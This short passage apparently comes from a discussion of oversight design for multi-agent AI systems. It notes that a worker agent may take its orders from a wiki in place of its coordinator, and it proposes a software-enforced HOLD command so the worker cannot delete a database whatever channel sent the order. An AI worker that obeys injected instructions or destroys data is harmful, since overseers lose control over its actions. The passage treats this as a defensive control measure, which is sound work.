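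Being able to sign as the coordinator also does little for an overseer if the worker is taking its orders from a wiki. A command key works better if software enforces its HOLD command, because the worker then can't delete the database, whichever channel the order to delete it came through.
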